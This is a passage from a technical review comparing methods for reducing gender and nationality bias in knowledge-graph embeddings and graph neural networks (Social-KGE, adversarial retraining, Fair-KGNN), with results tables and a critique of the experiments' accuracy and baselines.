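Sasaki compared changing the data with changing the training as ways to reduce bias in graph neural networks, which classify each person partly from the people linked to them. The networks classified people in the knowledge graph YAGO as working either in politics and education or in the arts. Before debiasing, the share placed in the first group differed by 24 percentage points between Western and non-Western nationalities. FairDrop, which deletes links that contribute to bias, halved this difference but lowered accuracy from 70% to 62%. FairGNN, an adversarial method, reduced the difference from 24 points to 19, with an accuracy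 of 67%.

The Wikidata results for gender seem to favor adversarial training even more, but probably because the ordinary model and FairGNN both labeled nearly everyone a politician, which left little room for a gender gap. About 67% of the people in that dataset are politicians, and both models were right about 67% of the time. The difference between men and women in the share labeled as politicians was 2.0 points for the ordinary model, 0.2 for FairGNN and 19.5 after undersampling, which balances the data by discarding examples. Undersampling raised accuracy to 72%, and the gap appeared when the model began to distinguish politicians from other people.

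## Fine-tuning and retraining tested side by side

In 2022, Chuang and colleagues compared the paired fine-tuning update, which they called Social-KGE, with Fisher and colleagues' adversarial retraining, which they called Debiasing-KGE. They also tested their own method, Fair-KGNN. The journal version of their paper, *Fair-RGNN*, appeared in February 2025. Fine-tuning mostly produced smaller fairness gaps than adversarial retraining, but weaknesses in the experiments make this result hard to rely on.

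### Two fairness gaps and two tests

On FB15k-237 and Pokec-KG, the models predict occupations and the sensitive attribute is gender. Chuang and colleagues built Pokec-KG from profiles on a Slovak social network, using five relations: age, gender, education, field of work and region. On NBA-players, built from records of the 2016–17 basketball season, the models predict which of six salary groups a player belongs to, and the sensitive attribute is nationality (US or non-US).

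The statistical parity gap compares how often a model predicts an occupation for men and for women:

ΔSP = (1/|C|) Σ |P(ŷ = c | male) − P(ŷ = c | female)|

Here C is the set of occupations, ŷ is the prediction, and the sum runs over every occupation c. The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison among people who really hold the occupation, so that the true answer y is c:

ΔEO = (1/|C|) Σ |P(ŷ = c | y = c, male) − P(ŷ = c | y = c, female)|

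If a model predicts "nurse" for 2% of men and 10% of women, that occupation adds 0.08 to the first sum. If it correctly labels 30% of male nurses and 50% of female nurses, it adds 0.20 to the second. The two sums can diverge because a model that chose at random which women to label as bankers could predict "banker" for equal shares of men and women and still miss most of the real female bankers.

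Chuang and colleagues calculated both gaps in two tests. The person test uses the ordinary task of predicting someone's occupation. The path test measures whether an occupation is associated more with one gender, along the path from occupation to person to gender. No triple joins an occupation directly to a gender, and Chuang and colleagues do not explain exactly how they scored the link between the two.

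### What happened to TransE

The table compares ordinary TransE with the two existing remedies. Lower gaps are better.

| Dataset and method | MRR | Path test, ΔSP | Path test, ΔEO | Person test, ΔSP | Person test, ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.1605 | 0.0209 | 0.0153 | 0.0124 | 0.0181 |
| FB15k-237, fine-tuned | 0.1592 | 0.0053 | 0.0111 | 0.0119 | 0.0064 |
| FB15k-237, adversarial | 0.1352 | 0.0106 | 0.0420 | 0.0233 | 0.0261 |
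| Pokec-KG, TransE | 0.0717 | 0.0696 | 0.0011 | 0.0004 | 0.0012 |
| Pokec-KG, fine-tuned | 0.0696 | 0.0017 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| Pokec-KG, adversarial | 0.1220 | 0.1120 | 0.0031 | 0.0590 | 0.0067 |
| NBA-players, TransE | 0.2082 | 0.2357 | 0.1435 | 0.2571 | 0.2490 |
| NBA-players, fine-tuned | 0.2262 | 0.1071 | 0.1152 | 0.0428 | 0.2584 |
| NBA-players, adversarial | 0.2758 | 0.1142 | 0.1139 | 0.0857 | 0.1514 |

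On FB15k-237, fine-tuning removed three-quarters of the parity gap in the path test and lowered the MRR by less than 1%. Adversarial retraining removed half of that gap, lowered the MRR by 16% and made the other three gaps worse. Across the three datasets, fine-tuning reduced 11 of the 12 gaps, while adversarial retraining reduced five.

Some of those 11 improvements are tiny. The parity gap in the person test, which is closest to what most users would care about, fell by only 4% on FB15k-237. On Pokec-KG the gap was already 0.0004, so there was almost nothing to remove.

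The exception is the equal opportunity gap in the person test on NBA-players, which rose from 0.2490 to 0.2584 with fine-tuning, while the parity gap in the same test fell from 0.2571 to 0.0428. Fine-tuning evidently made the model assign salary groups to US and non-US players at similar rates without making it equally good at recognizing each group's real salaries. Adversarial retraining gave a much smaller equal opportunity gap of 0.1514.

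The NBA-players figures probably come from a small number of players, though. All 14 parity gaps reported for the seven models other than Fair-KGNN are within 0.0001 of a multiple of 1/140, whereas a large test set would give more finely spaced values. The rise of 0.0094 and some of the improvements could therefore be due to a few players.

### Bias along longer paths

Chuang and colleagues object that both existing methods address only the link between people and gender. In their example, five of eight engineers are men. They argue that even if a method makes each engineer's gender unrecognizable, "engineer" can stay closer to "male" than to "female" because the method has not corrected the vectors for the occupation and the genders.

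They mainly study graph neural networks, which calculate an entity's vector from those of its neighbors. They used two, RGCN and CompGCN. Each layer of RGCN multiplies each neighbor's vector by a set of weights for its relation to the entity, averages the results, and adds the entity's own weighted vector. CompGCN first combines each neighbor's vector with the relation's vector.

If we ignore the weights and set "male" to 1 and "female" to −1, one layer passes these values to the engineers. The next layer averages the values of five men and three women into "engineer", which gets (5 − 3) / 8 = 0.25. A third layer can pass that value to a newly added engineer whose gender nobody recorded. Gender information can therefore spread through the occupation even though no triple links the two directly.

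The objection is weaker for the paired update in dot-product TransE. That model passes no messages between entities, and once the update closes everyone's attribute gap, the male component of "engineer" adds the same amount to everyone's score. The component still matters to anyone who compares occupation vectors directly or trains another model on them.

The results do not fit the objection well either. On FB15k-237, the parity gap fell far more in the path test than in the person test, whereas the objection implies that fine-tuning people's vectors should help in the person test and fail in the path test. The update that Fisher and colleagues defined does not change the vectors for occupations and genders, so if the path test used only those vectors and their relations, its result could not have changed. Either the test also uses people's vectors or Social-KGE changes more than the original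 update does.

The evidence that message passing adds bias is better. RGCN uses DistMult's score function, so comparing the two shows roughly what the layers contribute. Nine of the 12 gaps were larger with RGCN, and on FB15k-237 the parity gap in the person test rose from 0.0398 to 0.1406. Chuang and colleagues also report larger gaps with two or three layers than with one. Longer paths don't always mean more bias, however, since going from two layers to three reduced three of RGCN's four gaps on FB15k-237.

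In *k-hop Fairness*, Marey, Viard and Laclau (2026) measured bias in social networks separately at each distance between people. They found that link-prediction models reproduced the network's biases at several distances, and that rewiring the network to change the bias at one distance affected it at others. Their links connect people rather than occupations and genders, but the finding supports the general idea that correcting direct links is not always enough.

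### Fair-KGNN's two loss terms

Fair-KGNN adds a fairness loss to the training of a graph neural network. For an occupation e_p and a gender e_a, it multiplies four vectors coordinate by coordinate, which the symbol ⊙ denotes:

Φ_a = e_p ⊙ r_p ⊙ r_g ⊙ e_a

Here r_p and r_g are the relations for profession and gender. Φ_b is the same product for the other gender. The first loss term, sensitive bias mitigation (SBM), reduces the distance between the two:

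‖Φ_a − Φ_b‖ = ‖e_p ⊙ r_p ⊙ r_g ⊙ (e_a − e_b)‖

The expression on the right, which follows from the definition, contains the attribute direction, e_a − e_b. Training could therefore shrink the distance by making "male" and "female" identical, which would destroy the model's gender information. The second term, entity relation preservation (ERP), counters this by rewarding a large distance between them, ‖e_a − e_b‖. This leaves training to shrink either the occupation's coordinates where the genders differ, much as Bourli did by projecting professions, or the relations' weights there.

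Chuang and colleagues combine the terms as a ratio and add it to the ordinary loss, L₀:

L = L₀ + μ σ(average ‖Φ_a − Φ_b‖) / σ(‖e_a − e_b‖)

The average runs over occupations, and σ is the sigmoid function, which keeps each part between 0.5 and 1 here because distances can't be negative. They tried values of μ from 0.3 to 1 and chose 0.7. They report that at 1, ERP pushed the genders so far apart that SBM no longer worked.

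They originally defined an occupation's bias as the difference between the lengths of Φ_a and Φ_b, but trained with the distance between the two vectors because they could optimize it. The distance is the better measure. Suppose the first three vectors multiply to (0.6, 0.8), "male" is (1, 0.4) and "female" is (−1, 0.4). Then Φ_a is (0.6, 0.32) and Φ_b is (−0.6, 0.32). The occupation is strongly male, but the two lengths are equal, so the original measure is zero. The distance is 1.2. This flaw in the original measure weakens their case study, which used it to show that Fair-KGNN reduced the bias of "fashion model", "politician" and "sportsperson".

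They trained each network with SBM alone and then with both terms to separate the effects of the two. These are the results for three layers on FB15k-237.

| Model | MRR | Path test, ΔSP | Path test, ΔEO | Person test, ΔSP | Person test, ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGCN | 0.1701 | 0.0271 | 0.0531 | 0.1406 | 0.2492 |
| RGCN with SBM | 0.1642 | 0.0011 | 0.0338 | 0.0178 | 0.2711 |
| RGCN with both | 0.1711 | 0.0190 | 0.0038 | 0.0497 | 0.1364 |
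| CompGCN | 0.2221 | 0.0341 | 0.0343 | 0.0513 | 0.0633 |
| CompGCN with SBM | 0.2210 | 0.0116 | 0.0110 | 0.0143 | 0.0208 |
| CompGCN with both | 0.2238 | 0.0003 | 0.0083 | 0.0361 | 0.0312 |

SBM alone lowered the MRR, and adding ERP restored it. The drop was larger on Pokec-KG, where SBM cut RGCN's MRR from 0.0635 to 0.0377 and adding ERP raised it to 0.0665. But adding ERP lost some fairness, more than doubling the parity gap in the person test for both networks compared with SBM alone. SBM alone was the fairest version on only four of the table's eight gaps, though Chuang and colleagues conclude that it is the fairest.

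CompGCN's parity gap in the person test is 0.0513 in the main results, as above, but 0.0013 in the ablation. If the smaller number is right, Fair-KGNN made that gap much wider.

In the main results, the full Fair-KGNN lowered all 12 gaps for each network and never reduced the MRR by more than 3%. Neither remedy was as consistent with TransE. But fine-tuning with Social-KGE gave the smaller gap in seven of 12 cases against each version of Fair-KGNN, so Chuang and colleagues' results don't support their claim that Fair-KGNN was fairer than the existing remedies. For predicting people's occupations on FB15k-237, even ordinary TransE had smaller gaps than Fair-KGNN with CompGCN. The clearest advantage of that version is accuracy, with an MRR of 0.2238 against 0.1592 for Social-KGE.

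### Low accuracy

All the models were much less accurate than usual. The published scores below are from *Composition-based Multi-Relational Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), which introduced CompGCN.

| Model | MRR on FB15k-237, Chuang and colleagues | MRR on FB15k-237, published |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.161 | 0.294 |
| DistMult | 0.151 | 0.241 |
| RGCN | 0.170 | 0.248 |
| CompGCN | 0.222 | 0.355 |

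The small vectors that Chuang and colleagues used, with 64 numbers each, do not explain the difference. They trained TransE with the code that Sun and colleagues released for RotatE, and Sun and colleagues reached 0.298 with vectors of 50 numbers. Even with a simpler way of choosing false triples, TransE scored 0.242 at that size.

The models may have stopped learning too early. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (2020), a large reproduction study, had to train TransE for 4,000 epochs instead of the reported 1,000 to match its published results on another dataset. Chuang and colleagues give a learning rate of 0.001 to 0.01 for all the models in their main text, but a fixed 0.0001 in their appendix on baselines. If the appendix is right, the rival models' learning rate was at most a tenth of Fair-KGNN's.

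The models also had very little to learn from in Pokec-KG, because it contains 93,245 entities but only 84,539 triples, including the test data.

A model that is nearly always wrong will have small equal opportunity gaps, just as the graph-only models that Schwertmann and colleagues tested had small precision gaps. TransE's MRR on Pokec-KG was 0.07, which may explain why its gap was as small as 0.0012, and reducing that gap to 0.0002 achieves little. The overall MRR also covers all the relations, so it does not show how well any model predicted occupations.

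A better model may not need the message-passing layers that carry bias along paths. *Recipe-Controlled Decoder Audit for Structural Knowledge-Graph Completion* (2026) found that adding CompGCN layers to a well-trained ComplEx model raised the MRR only from 0.406 to 0.420 on FB15k-237 and lowered it from 0.697 to 0.678 on YAGO3-10. For some graphs, avoiding message passing may be easier than correcting its bias.

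### Two uncertain baselines

Chuang and colleagues do not describe Social-KGE in enough detail to show exactly what they tested. They write that they followed the 2019 paper and adjusted TransE with its bias score, but they do not give a step size, a number of steps or a stopping rule, or say whether they moved men and women in opposite directions. The 2019 paper does not supply these details, because its procedure moves everyone the same way and has no stopping point. *Fairness in Graph Mining* (2022), a survey from the same year as the comparison, still describes the update only as a measurement. *Fair-RGNN* links to source code, which is the first place to look for these settings before reusing the baseline.

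Social-KGE may have used a distance instead of the dot product as its score function, so its results can't confirm the exact formulas for α* or the side effects.

The adversarial results differ from those in the method's own paper, where the KL term lowered TransE's MRR on FB15K by only about 1%. Chuang and colleagues found a loss of 16% on FB15k-237, but gains of 70% on Pokec-KG and 32% on NBA-players. The datasets differ, and FB15k-237 is harder, but a fairness penalty is unlikely to improve accuracy by 70%. It is more likely that the retrained model and the ordinary TransE had different settings, in which case the differences between their results would not measure the effect of debiasing.

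Chuang and colleagues developed Fair-KGNN, so they also had more reason to tune it than its rivals. They averaged five runs for each result but did not report how much the runs varied, so a change in MRR from 0.1605 to 0.1592 may be noise. They also did not train a probe to test whether gender can still be predicted from the embeddings, which is possible even when the fairness gap is small. Kraft and Usbeck warned in their survey that some debiasing methods appear to work only under a narrow definition of bias.

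No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison. The nearest later work is Sasaki's 2025 benchmark, which tested other methods on a different task. The rule for when to stop training accounted for nearly half of the variation in both fairness gaps on its knowledge graphs, about as much as the choice of debiasing method. Chuang and colleagues stopped training early to prevent overfitting but did not say what rule they used. Sasaki also found that more accurate models tended to have larger parity gaps, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.87 on the three graphs. Fair-KGNN's fairness improvements, which came with almost no loss of accuracy, are unusual by comparison and need testing on well-trained models.
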